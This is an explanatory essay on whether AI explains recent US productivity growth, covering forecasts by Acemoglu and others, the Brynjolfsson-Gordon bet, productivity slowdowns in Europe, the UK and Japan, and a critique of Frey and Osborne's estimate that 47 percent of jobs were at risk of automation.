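Timing is also the main argument against crediting generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, after productivity growth had begun to recover, and firms needed time to adopt it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the recent pick-up mostly predates generative AI.

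In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Andrew McAfee reports that his colleague Daniel Rock, who developed the J-curve theory with Brynjolfsson and Syverson, thinks the AI now showing up in the productivity statistics is the machine learning of the 2010s. If so, the forecasters of the 2010s were right that the technology was valuable but expected it to matter too soon.

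Syverson's comparison of sectors comes closest to testing the J-curve theory industry by industry. He calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the sector's productivity growth by its share of hours worked. He then compared the change in this contribution from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025 with the share of firms using AI, weighted by employment, in a 2025 Census Bureau survey. Contributions improved more in sectors that used more AI, but there are so few sectors that the relationship could be due to chance.

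The uncertainty comes largely from retail, where productivity accelerated a lot although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson rightly calls this exclusion living dangerously, because dropping the sector that fits worst will improve almost any correlation. His comparison also starts in 2019, so it includes several years before generative AI was available.

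Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services), but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, whereas an effect of AI should have widened the gap between them. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, researchers at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, found in their main model that AI raises productivity. The result was less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

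The evidence from individual companies is no stronger. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that the share of these companies making deep use of AI rose from 1 percent in 2022 to 5.7 percent in 2025, with technology firms making up two-thirds of the 2025 total. It found no significant link between adoption and revenue per employee. Revenue per employee is a crude measure of productivity, because it also rises when a firm raises prices or outsources work.

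Goldman Sachs analysts also found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the whole economy, though they found gains of around 30 percent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

Experiments often find large gains from AI on single tasks, but these gains must be diluted across the economy. One reason is that firms use AI lightly. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed US executives and found adoption "widespread but shallow", with measured gains smaller than executives believed. Another is that speeding up one task does not help much if the next step is a bottleneck.

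Workers may also keep the time that AI saves them. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed a representative sample of Korean workers for the Bank of Korea. Just over half used generative AI at work, and it cut working time by 3.8 percent. If workers had used all the time they saved to produce more, output per hour would have risen by about 4 percent. But the correlation between time saved and extra output was close to zero, because people mostly took the time as leisure on the job. Their paid hours did not change, so the gain would not appear in official statistics. American workers may behave differently, but nothing about this mechanism is specific to Korea.

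### Forecasts of AI's contribution

Economists have also forecast how much AI will add over the coming years. The best-known low forecast is from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate, who multiplies four numbers:

**gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those that firms find worth automating × average cost saving × labour share**

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his inputs with those of other economists who use similar formulas. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made the best-known larger estimate. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by a research institute belonging to the AI company Anthropic, analyzes three scenarios without assigning them probabilities.

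| | Tasks affected | Share adopted | Cost saving | Labour share | Total gain | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years | 0.07 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.68 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years | 0.12 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 45% | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years | 0.51 points |
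| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years | 2.10 points |

(Korinek and colleagues express the saving in logarithms, so their 30 percent is a fall in cost of about 26 percent.)

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times Acemoglu's. They assume that AI affects three times as many tasks, that firms automate about twice the share of them, and that each automated task saves 50% more. Because these inputs multiply, moderate differences in each produce a large difference in the result.

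These are gains in total factor productivity. With capital's share at 40 percent, the previous section's formula converts them into about 0.1 points a year of growth in output per hour for Acemoglu and 1.1 points for Aghion and Bunel. Growth has picked up by 0.8 points since 2019. Acemoglu's full gain would account for only a small part of that, and Aghion and Bunel's would more than account for it, but neither forecast is for 2019 to 2026.

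Acemoglu's first two inputs imply that AI takes over 4.6 percent of tasks. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that Huxiu published in Chinese, he still expected AI to replace less than 5 percent of work in ten years. He pointed to speech recognition, which reached 95 percent accuracy in a 1997 product but did little for consumers over the next two decades. However, he chose his inputs in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own. In an October 2026 interview he acknowledged that agents had arrived sooner than he expected but maintained that firms were adopting them slowly, as a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports. His estimate of the cost saving now looks too low, though his estimate of adoption has held up better.

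Newer experiments point the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), people doing consulting, data-analysis and management tasks with AI earned 81.3 percent more per minute than a control group without it. The paper treats this as triple the saving in earlier estimates and estimates a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years. The comparison is shaky, because someone who works 81 percent faster needs 45 percent less time, which is less than twice Acemoglu's 27 percent. Using 45 percent in his formula raises the ten-year gain from 0.66 to about 1.1 percent, so nearly all of the remaining gap has to come from other assumptions, such as time savings that keep compounding as models improve.

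Other forecasts start with estimates for industries or broad classes of work. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, projected gains for 65 US industries and found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. Goldman Sachs forecast a 15 percent rise in US productivity over ten years once firms have widely adopted generative AI. One forecast that Cunningham (2025) collected assumes that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that they earn 60 percent of wages, which gives an 18 percent productivity gain over ten years. In effect, it assumes that every exposed worker gets the full benefit.

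Acemoglu's formula leaves out new products and faster research. Korinek and colleagues included faster research and found that it added well under 1 percent to output per hour by 2030 even in their extreme scenario, because physical tasks such as laboratory work still slow research down. They regard this as a lower bound, since their model omits some ways AI could speed up its own development.

Current data cannot show which scenario is right. Korinek and colleagues found that almost all of the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027, so an economy heading for the extreme scenario would look much like today's.

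### The bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a public bet on the website Long Bets. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in US private business outside farming averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The loser gives $400 to charities chosen by GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates them. Gordon argued that 1.8 percent was too high by past standards, since growth had averaged 1.1 percent in the 2010s. Brynjolfsson expected AI and other new technologies to reach the rising part of the J-curve, with help from government spending and low unemployment.

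The 27 quarters from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 make up 6.75 of the bet's ten years, at 2.3 percent a year. For the decade to average 1.8 percent, growth over the remaining 3.25 years has to be

**(10 × 1.8 − 6.75 × 2.3) / 3.25 ≈ 0.8 percent a year.**

If growth fell back to its 2007–2019 rate of 1.5 percent, the decade would still average about 2.0 percent and Brynjolfsson would win. For Gordon to win, growth over the remaining three years would have to average less than it did in the earlier decade he cited as evidence for his side.

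A long run of weak quarters could bring that about, and output per hour did fall for a time after the 2020 spike. Revisions could also help him. In March 2026 BLS raised growth since 2019 by 0.2 points, and a cut of the same size would raise the required rate by about 0.4 points. The bet covers private business, whereas the 2.3 percent figure includes government enterprises such as the postal service, but these are too small to matter much.

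By August 2026, 14 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had predicted whether private nonfarm business productivity growth would average over 1.8 percent per year. Together they gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance of being right, which looks low after the strong third quarter.

The terms of the bet do not mention AI, so Brynjolfsson could win because of post-pandemic job-switching or ordinary investment. Gordon had agreed that the pandemic would raise productivity a little by speeding up the move to digital work. In Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), he said that AI will raise productivity but will not transform the economy as electricity did. Three more years of 2 percent productivity growth would be compatible with that view, though he would lose $400.

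## Europe, the United Kingdom and Japan: a slowdown that has lasted

Most other rich countries have had no pick-up like the American one. According to the OECD, median growth in GDP per hour worked among its members fell from 2.0 percent a year in 2001–2007 to 1.0 percent in 2008–2019 and 0.8 percent in 2020–2024. In 2024 alone it was 0.4 percent, while US output per hour grew 2.2 percent.

The chapter is inconsistent about the earlier period. Its summary gives median growth for 2001–2007 as 1.8 percent. The summary also estimates that output per hour would now be 10 to 20 percent higher if the earlier trend had continued, but the body of the chapter puts the loss at 10 to 12 percent for the major economies, or $9 to $11 per hour worked. Compounding the medians over the 17 years to 2024 gives a loss of 16 percent from the lower starting rate and 19 percent from the higher one, though this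 is only a rough check because no single country follows the median. Growth has roughly halved on any of these figures.

Losing 47 percent of jobs to machines over 20 years would have required labour productivity growth of about 3.2 percent a year, more than three times what the median country managed. In 18 of the 21 countries for which the OECD can break down GDP growth, extra hours of work made the largest contribution in the latest year. Multifactor productivity fell in 14 of them. Most of these economies grew mainly by using more labour, which is close to the opposite of what the forecasts described.

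### The gap with the United States

In 2000 the European Union produced about 90 percent as much per hour worked as the United States, but by 2024 it produced only 75 percent as much. Japan, one of the heaviest users of industrial robots, fell from 73 percent to 62 percent. US output per hour grew 1.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2024, compared with 1.1 percent in both the EU and Japan.

In 2024, the United States produced $84.10 per hour worked, in 2020 prices, and Japan produced about $52. South Korea and Poland have reached Japan's level, up from $14 and $20 in 1995. Growth in the countries that were catching up therefore kept the OECD median from being even lower.

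Comparisons of productivity levels can mislead. Ireland ranks highest, at $135.70 an hour, largely because multinational companies book profits and hold patents there. A measure of Irish national income that excludes most of these effects was 57 percent of GDP in 2024. The EU's decline relative to the United States is harder to dismiss, but economists disagree about how much of it is real.

### Constant prices and current prices

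Statisticians compare output across countries by converting it to a common currency at purchasing power parities, exchange rates calculated so that the same basket of goods costs the same everywhere. A constant-price comparison uses one year's parities and calculates other years from each country's inflation-adjusted growth rate. A current-price comparison uses each year's own prices. The OECD's fall from 90 to 75 percent is a constant-price figure.

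Europe hardly fell behind the United States when measured at current prices. The economist Paul Krugman found in *Europe v America* that the EU economy was slightly smaller than the American one in both 2007 and 2024. In *Challenging the Narrative of European Decline*, he compared output per hour in the euro area and the United States, and again Europe fell behind at constant prices but not at current ones.

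He explained the difference with an imaginary example. The United States and the EU have 100 workers each. Half the Americans make technology and everyone else makes other goods. Each worker makes one unit, and every unit costs the same. Then American technology workers become twice as productive, and the price of technology halves.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US output | 50 technology, 50 other | 100 technology, 50 other |
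| EU output | 100 other | 100 other |
| EU output as a share of US output, at each year's own prices | 100% | 100% |
| The same, at the old prices | 100% | 67% |
| The same, at the new prices | 133% | 100% |

American output has risen by half at the old prices, but it buys no more of the other goods than before. Europeans, who buy technology at half the price, have gained as much as Americans have. Krugman concludes that Europe is not getting poorer relative to the United States.

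His critics use almost the same example against him. In Silicon Continent's *European stagnation is real*, Luis Garicano imagines America producing twice as much software at half the price. Output measured at current prices would not change, even though the amount of software had doubled. In the same publication's *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity*, Garicano, Philippe Aghion and Antonin Bergeaud add that a series of current-price comparisons cannot be used to measure productivity growth.

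The two sides are largely answering different questions. Current prices are better for comparing what people in two places can afford, while constant prices are better for testing whether machines have replaced labour, because that test depends on how much an hour of work produces. In Krugman's example, an American technology worker produces twice as much.

Seth Ackerman, in *Europe's productivity keeps outpacing the US*, accepts constant prices in principle but doubts that national statistical offices measure inflation in comparable ways. Between 2008 and 2018, official price indexes for mobile phones fell 18 percent in Australia, 52 percent in the United States and more than 90 percent in the United Kingdom, though phone makers sell much the same phones everywhere. From 2005 to 2015, television prices fell 85 percent in the US index and rose 8 percent in Japan's. The constant-price series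 carries such differences back in time, and it shows Western Europe's economy in 1990 as 30 percent larger than America's, which Ackerman calls absurd.

Part of that oddity would appear even with perfect data. The last row of the table puts the EU a third ahead in the earlier year because the new, low price of technology makes past American output look small. The phone indexes also matter less than they seem to. Imports don't count towards GDP, so if a country imports its phones and its statisticians use the same index for the imports, an error mostly cancels out.

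Ackerman prefers a series from the Penn World Table, a database of national incomes, which uses the results of every round of international price surveys instead of only the latest. In that series, Western European output per hour was 92 percent of the US level in the early 2010s and 94 percent in the early 2020s. His 17 countries include Switzerland, Norway and the United Kingdom and leave out the EU's poorer eastern members, so the level is not comparable with the OECD's 75 percent. The trend is more informative and is nearly flat, but the data end in 2021, before most of the recent American growth.

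The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *On the US-EU Debate* (2026) suggests that both kinds of measure may be wrong. The OECD warns that the size of the gap depends on which year's prices it uses, though the United States is ahead whichever year it chooses.

None of this changes the slowdown much, because economists measure a country's productivity growth from its own output, hours and prices, without converting currencies. As in the United States, errors in price indexes could explain the slowdown only if they had become much larger.

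### The crisis of 2008 or an earlier trend

The slowdown in Europe is harder to date than the American one because the financial crisis arrived at about the same time. Fernald and colleagues examined the large European economies alongside the United States and found that slower multifactor productivity growth was the immediate cause in both. The result held when they allowed for data revisions and investment in assets such as software and research. They then considered whether the crisis did lasting damage or whether the trend had already weakened everywhere and the crisis hid the change.

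Fernald and colleagues found it hard to tell from European data whether the slowdown came from a common trend or from damage from the financial crisis. The best evidence for a common trend comes from the United States, where productivity growth slowed before the crisis. European firms adopt many methods that American firms developed, so a slower flow of new methods would reach Europe too, perhaps a few years late. A shared slowdown would also follow from Gordon's claim that the great inventions are behind us, and from the evidence that new ideas take more research to find. Fernald and colleagues therefore give the common trend an important role, without ruling out damage from the crisis.

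The World Bank, by contrast, attributes the decline in advanced economies after the crisis almost entirely to weak investment. Some of this disagreement is about accounting. Suppose capital's share of income is 40 percent and multifactor productivity growth falls from 1.2 to 0.6 percent a year. Once firms have adjusted their investment, growth in output per hour falls from 2.0 to 1.0 percent, about what happened to the OECD median. The usual formula attributes 0.4 points of that fall to slower capital deepening, even though firms in this example invested less only because productivity was growing more slowly.

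That effect accounts for 40 percent of the fall, but its share could be larger if firms responded with a delay. If multifactor productivity slowed in the mid-2000s and firms took several years to cut investment, a comparison that starts at the crisis would miss much of the original cause. Firms may also have invested too little for other reasons, such as weak demand or banks that would not lend, in which case the crisis did matter.

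Research cited by the OECD found that new methods were spreading more slowly from leading firms to the rest, which is another possible cause of the slowdown. If it is the main cause, the forecasters of the 2010s may have been right about what machines could do but overestimated how quickly ordinary employers would buy them.

Weak firms may also have stayed open too long. If two firms have 50 workers each, and one produces $60 an hour per worker and the other $40, the average is $50. Moving ten workers from the weaker firm to the stronger one raises the average to $52, a gain of 4 percent, though neither firm has improved. Low interest rates and lenient banks can keep the weaker firm alive and its workers in place. Economists call such companies zombie firms. The OECD cites evidence that they contributed to the stagnation of multifactor productivity, but calls this only a partial explanation.

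### How large was Britain's slowdown?

For years the United Kingdom was the standard example of an extreme slowdown. *Trend setters* (2025), by the Resolution Foundation think tank, put growth in output per hour at 2.2 percent a year before the financial crisis and 0.5 percent after it. British economists called the slowdown the "productivity puzzle".

Part of the United Kingdom's measured slowdown came from a mistake in counting hours. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) used to rely on the Labour Force Survey, which asks a sample of people how long they worked. Taylor (2026) explains in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* that the survey came to overstate average hours by a growing amount, which made productivity growth look too slow. Fewer and fewer people were answering the survey.

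The new method starts with people's usual hours and adjusts for holidays, sickness, other absences and overtime. The ONS (2026) found that most of the difference from the old method came from checking usual hours against its separate survey of hours and earnings and from counting annual leave explicitly. Average weekly hours appear to have fallen by about 5 percent between 2007 and 2024, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026). The old method showed a 1 percent rise.

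| Growth in UK output per hour | Old survey measure | New measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2019, per year | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 2009–2019, per year | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 2019 to third quarter of 2026, total | 3.4% | 8.8% |

Rates measured from 2009 are higher because they leave out the recession. For 2007–2019, the revision moved the United Kingdom from second worst to second best in the G7 group of large rich economies.

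If British output per hour had kept growing by 2.2 percent a year, it would have been about 22 percent higher in 2019 than the old figures showed, and about 15 percent higher than the new ones show. The revision removed roughly a third of the shortfall. The remaining slowdown, from about 2.2 to 1.0 percent a year, is close to the OECD median, so less of it needs to be explained by factors peculiar to Britain, such as its unusually large banking sector.

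The revision did not change output, wages or incomes, and it did not close the productivity gap with Britain's neighbours. Output per hour is still about 10 percent higher in France and 20 percent higher in Germany than in Britain. If British productivity grew faster than people thought but ended up at much the same level, it must have started further behind, and the Resolution Foundation concludes that most of the gap predates the crisis.

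The ONS mainly lowered its estimate of hours per job, not of the number of jobs, so its revision gives little support to the idea that machines had been quietly removing jobs. Shorter usual hours account for about 47 percent of the fall in average hours since 1997, and changes in the mix of employment for another 31 percent. Longer holidays explain some of the rest.

Counting workers has been difficult too. *The boom in the denominator* (Du, 2026) reports that over the six quarters to early 2026, the Labour Force Survey showed employee numbers rising by 377,000 while tax records showed them falling by 133,000. The ONS had improved the survey from January 2024, and as the survey found more of the people who had jobs, it overstated employment growth. In August 2024 the ONS began publishing a measure that used tax records but still took average hours from the survey. This measure became the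 headline figure in November 2026.

### The official forecaster's cut

These errors matter because the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, must assume a rate of productivity growth to project tax revenue. In October 2026 it estimated that productivity growth half a percentage point slower than forecast could add £40 billion to government borrowing, and growth half a point faster could cut it by £50 billion.

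For years, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) expected productivity growth to recover. Its *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) acknowledges that these forecasts were too optimistic and that the OBR had lowered its medium-term growth assumption over ten years from around 2.2 percent to 1.25 percent.

In November 2025 the OBR cut its productivity growth assumption by another 0.3 points, to about 1.0 percent. It said the expected rebounds from the pandemic and the energy crisis had "not materialised", according to the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025). The ONS published revised historical figures ten months later, and the lower assumption now matches growth in 2007–2019, a period that includes a severe recession, and is below the 1.3 percent a year that followed.

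The revisions came too late for the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October. In that forecast, trend productivity growth slows to 0.7 percent in 2027, largely because of higher energy prices, and recovers to 1.1 percent in 2031. The OBR plans to take account of the new data in its next forecast. The case for raising the assumption is fairly strong, but the ONS still labels the new series as in development, and two large revisions in opposite directions within two years would inspire little confidence.

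### More output from fewer hours

British output per hour grew 2.5 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and output per worker grew 2.0 percent, the fastest since early 2018 outside the pandemic. Since 2019 output per hour has grown by about 1.2 percent a year, slightly faster than in 2007–2019 and about half the American rate, although the US figure leaves out farms and most of government.

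Over the latest year output rose 2.0 percent while hours fell 0.5 percent. Machines replacing workers would produce this pattern, but so could other causes, and the changes are very small. Du, who runs the Productivity Institute, a British research organisation, attributes most of the improvement in productivity to weaker growth in labour input. GDP grew only 1.3 percent a year in the two years to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.0 percent in 2016–2019. Du was writing before the ONS corrected its count of hours, so the split may change.

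Business closures could be part of the explanation. In 2024, 14 percent of British firms closed and 12.6 percent were new, the second year running in which closures outnumbered openings. If a struggling restaurant shuts and a better one hires its staff, average productivity rises, just as it does when a zombie firm fails. Employment in hotels and restaurants fell 2.8 percent in the year to July 2026, compared with 0.3 percent across the economy. Employers' payroll taxes and the minimum wage both rose in April 2025, and those increases seem a likelier cause of the job losses than robots. Du thinks it is still unclear whether British firms have themselves become more productive. Finding out would take data on individual firms.

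The OBR looked for signs of AI in the figures for each sector. Output per worker grew faster between late 2024 and mid-2026 than in 2016–2019 in information and communication (7.6 percent a year, up from 5.6) and in professional and technical services (3.7 percent, up from 1.1). But it also grew faster in hotels and restaurants (3.2 percent, up from 1.1) and in shops and wholesalers (2.4 percent, up from 1.2), where AI has probably changed less. In finance, which should be among the industries most exposed to AI, growth fell from 2.5 to 0.3 percent. Only 30 percent of British businesses reported using any AI in September 2026, though that was double the share two years earlier.

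## The estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk

Many of the alarming figures about automation in the 2010s came from one working paper, *The Future of Employment* by Frey and Osborne (2013). By August 2019 it had been cited more than 4,100 times, as Coelli and Borland (2019) report in *Behind the headline number*, and researchers had applied its scores to countries including Germany, Japan and South Africa. Coelli and Borland also write in *Should we believe headlines*, an article in The Conversation, that the study led to calls for a universal basic income.

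### From 70 occupations to 702

Economists had long expected computers to take over routine tasks, which programmers can write down as rules. Frey and Osborne thought machine learning had removed that limit, because a computer that finds patterns in data does not need anyone to write the rules. They concluded that engineers could already automate almost any task for which they had enough data, with three exceptions that they called engineering bottlenecks: handling objects in cluttered or irregular places, creative work, and work that depends on understanding or persuading other people.

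Frey and Osborne scored occupations using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and abilities each occupation involves. They combined its 903 entries into 702 occupations, which covered 97 percent of US jobs in 2010.

Frey and Osborne began by labelling 70 occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt most confident about. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the O*NET description of each one and labelled it 1 if they thought state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 otherwise. They allowed for the possibility that employers would simplify the work first. Coelli and Borland count 37 occupations labelled 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, accountants and technical writers. The 33 labelled 0 include surgeons, chief executives, plumbers and waiters.

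Next they chose nine O*NET measures to represent the bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | Measures |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, knowledge of fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

O*NET rates the level of each ability that an occupation requires. Screwing in a light bulb takes a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges quickly takes a medium level, and open-heart surgery takes a high level.

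A statistical classifier then linked the nine ratings to the labels. It gives each occupation a score *f*, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability:

**probability of automation = 1/(1 + e^(−*f*))**

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. In the simplest version, *f* is a weighted sum of the nine ratings. Frey and Osborne got better results with a more flexible method, a Gaussian process, in which an occupation's score depends mostly on the labels of the occupations with the most similar ratings. An occupation unlike any of the 70 gets a probability close to 0.5.

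They tested the classifier by fitting it to a random half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, and repeated this 100 times. Given one occupation they had labelled 1 and one they had labelled 0, the classifier assigns the first a higher probability about 89 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the simpler version and 50 percent for guessing.

Finally they applied the classifier to all 702 occupations. They included the original 70 because they thought some of their own labels might be wrong. Osborne and Frey (2018) recall in *Automation and the future of work* that they had labelled waiters as safe, for example, but the classifier did not. They counted jobs in occupations with a probability of at least 0.7 as high risk, which came to 47 percent of the total, or about 65 million jobs. Another 19 percent were at medium risk and 33 percent, with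 probabilities below 0.3, were at low risk.

A probability of 0.9 means that an occupation's nine ratings look very much like those of the occupations that a group of researchers thought machines could do in 2013. It doesn't mean that machines will take 90 percent of the occupation's jobs, or that they have a 90 percent chance of taking them by some date.

### Problems with the labels and the cut-off

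Every later step depends on the 70 labels. The test of the classifier shows only that it can reproduce the researchers' opinions, and Handel objects that nobody validated those opinions against outside evidence. The test also used the occupations the researchers were surest about, so the other 632 were probably harder to judge.

Coelli and Borland find some of the labels hard to understand. Frey and Osborne labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the O*NET tasks for these jobs include interviewing workers and conferring with company officials. The label looks less odd now that AI systems can read and interpret documents, but it was supposed to reflect what the equipment of 2013 could do. The researchers were also told to assume the data would be available, even though collecting information is an important part of many of these jobs.

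Another criticism is that the scores contradict the theory on manual work. Occupations that need more dexterity should be harder to automate, yet the average rating for manual dexterity was 36 in high-risk occupations and 22 in low-risk ones. These averages overstate the contradiction, because managers and lawyers need little dexterity but their jobs score as low risk for needing a lot of negotiation and persuasion. When Coelli and Borland put all nine measures into one model of the labels, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces both made a job less likely to be labelled automatable, as the theory predicts, but finger dexterity and negotiation made it more likely.

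The choice of cut-off matters more. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of US employees at high risk for a range of cut-offs. (They left out the self-employed, so their figure at 0.7 is 48 percent instead of 47.)

| Cut-off for high risk | Share of jobs above it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 17% |

No cut-off is obviously the right one, and a headline of 17 percent or 64 percent would have had as much support as 47.

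### How "at risk" became "will be lost"

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They said they had not tried to estimate how many jobs machines would actually take, and they listed what they had left out, including wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. But readers had some reason to take the paper for a forecast, because it told them to see the probabilities as "a rough timeline" and expected computers to replace most transport and logistics workers in a first wave.

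People who repeated the number often left out the qualifications. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) summarised the result as 47 percent of workers in jobs that computers could do within the next 10 to 20 years, without the "perhaps". Handel's article for BLS gives the period as 2010 to 2030. His slides quote a 2015 International Labour Organization report that applied the method to five Southeast Asian countries and put 56 percent of jobs at high risk of "displacement", which implies that workers lose their jobs, not just that computers could do their tasks.

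Some of the worst distortions came from critics. *Oops* (2022), from ITIF, the think tank that published Atkinson and Wu's study, attributes to Frey and Osborne the claim that "47 percent of jobs will be destroyed", and then shows that this did not happen. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, which urges policymakers to be cautious about such studies, says they suggest that the number of jobs "will decline by some 9 to 47 percent". The 9 percent comes from Arntz and her colleagues, who had argued at length that their figure was not a forecast of job losses. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Handel quotes, complained that Frey and Osborne's paper seemed to say the number of US grounds workers would fall from a million to 50,000. That is the 95 percent fall you get if you treat a probability of 0.95 as the share of jobs that will disappear.

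Oxford did little to correct the impression. The Oxford Martin School, where Frey and Osborne did the work, called their result "a startling prediction" in *Robot-proof* (2019). The two researchers also helped the BBC build an online tool called "Will a robot take your job?", according to Oxford's submission to the REF, the UK's assessment of university research.

In 2018 Osborne and Frey replied that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not address the pace of automation. The claim about pace is hard to square with the study's phrase "a rough timeline". Frey also called it a prediction himself, telling the New Statesman that he was confident it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

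### Scoring workers instead of occupations

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn thought the main mistake was to score whole occupations, since machines take over tasks, and people with the same job title do different tasks. They used an OECD survey of adult skills, in which workers report what they do at work. They attached Frey and Osborne's scores to the American workers in the survey and estimated how the scores varied with tasks, education, pay and other characteristics. This gave them a formula for scoring individual workers in the United States and 20 other countries.

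Only 9 percent of American workers scored 70 percent or more. The average for the 21 countries was also 9 percent, and the figures ranged from 6 percent in South Korea to 12 percent in Austria and Germany. Researchers who had earlier applied the American occupational scores to German jobs got 59 percent.

Bookkeeping clerks show how the unit of analysis changes the answer. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a probability of 98 percent, which is above the cut-off, so out of every 100 clerks they counted 100 as at risk. Arntz and her colleagues found in another US survey that only 24 of every 100 do their work without either group work or face-to-face contact. If machines can't do those two things, then 24 clerks are at risk and 76 are not. For retail salespeople, the number falls from 100 to 4. (This is an illustration that they give, and the full method takes account of many more characteristics.)

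Neither count shows how many clerks an employer would need. Suppose the 76 clerks who have meetings and group work spend a tenth of their time on them. Machines could then do the other nine-tenths of their work, and about eight people could handle all the meetings and group work. The task-based method treats all 76 jobs as fairly safe, even though most of them could go. But if the clerks used the saved time for other work the employer valued, all 76 might stay. Arntz and colleagues expect a lot of this kind of adjustment, which is one reason they warn against reading even 9 percent as a forecast.

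Differences between workers probably do not explain most of the gap between 47 and 9 percent either. Osborne and Frey argued that a cashier or a taxi driver does much the same job everywhere. They added that even where tasks vary, companies can simplify the work to suit the machine. They gave the example of farm labourers in 1900, who worked in varying soil and weather but nearly all eventually used tractors.

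Coelli and Borland, who are otherwise very critical of the 47 percent, also think the explanation lies in the survey that Arntz and her colleagues used, which sorts workers into only 39 broad occupational groups. Suppose a group contains 50 people in an occupation that scores 0.95 and 50 in one that scores 0.35. With detailed job titles, half of the group is at high risk. If the data don't separate the two occupations, everyone gets about 0.65 and nobody is at high risk. Arntz and her colleagues used workers' answers about their tasks to separate them, but this would recover only part of the difference. A low estimate can therefore come from broad occupational categories as well as from real differences between jobs.

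Osborne and Frey also objected to the use of personal characteristics. Under the formula, a taxi driver with a doctorate has a safer job than one without, though a self-driving car would replace either.

Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, avoided some of these problems. They also scored individual workers, in 32 countries, but used finer occupational groups and left out demographic characteristics. They put 14 percent of jobs at high risk, meaning a probability of automation above 70 percent, and another 32 percent between 50 and 70 percent. Lowering the cut-off to 50 percent would raise their headline figure from 14 to 46 percent. Frey and Osborne's scores for the United States give 64 percent at that cut-off, so the two estimates are closer at 50 percent than at 70 percent.

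The OECD, which published the study, presented the lower number as reassuring. But a heading in its *Policy Brief on the Future of Work* (2018) reads "only one in seven jobs may be lost to automation", which again turned an estimate of technical potential into one of job losses.

Osborne and Frey point out that their classifier reproduces the 70 labels more accurately than Nedelkoska and Quintini's simpler model does, which is a good reason to prefer it if the labels are right. But all three estimates use those labels, so an error in them would affect all three, and the two lower estimates, 9 and 14 percent, are not independent evidence that the true figure is low. Arntz and her colleagues suspect that the experts were too optimistic about the technology, in which case even 9 percent is too high.

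A country can also score low because it has already automated. Arntz and her colleagues found smaller shares of jobs at high risk in countries that had invested more in information technology, perhaps because machines there already do the tasks that the method would count as automatable.

### What happened to employment in high-risk jobs

It is fairer to test the scores by whether employment grew more slowly in high-scoring occupations than by whether 47 percent of jobs disappeared, because employment also depends on demand, trade and population. Georgieff and Milanez (2021) ran this test on Nedelkoska and Quintini's scores in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, and Coelli and Borland ran it on Frey and Osborne's.

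| Scores and period | Growth in high-risk jobs | Growth in other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nedelkoska and Quintini, 21 countries, 2012–2019 | 6% | 18% |
| Frey and Osborne, United States, 2010–2018 | 12.0% | 15.5% |
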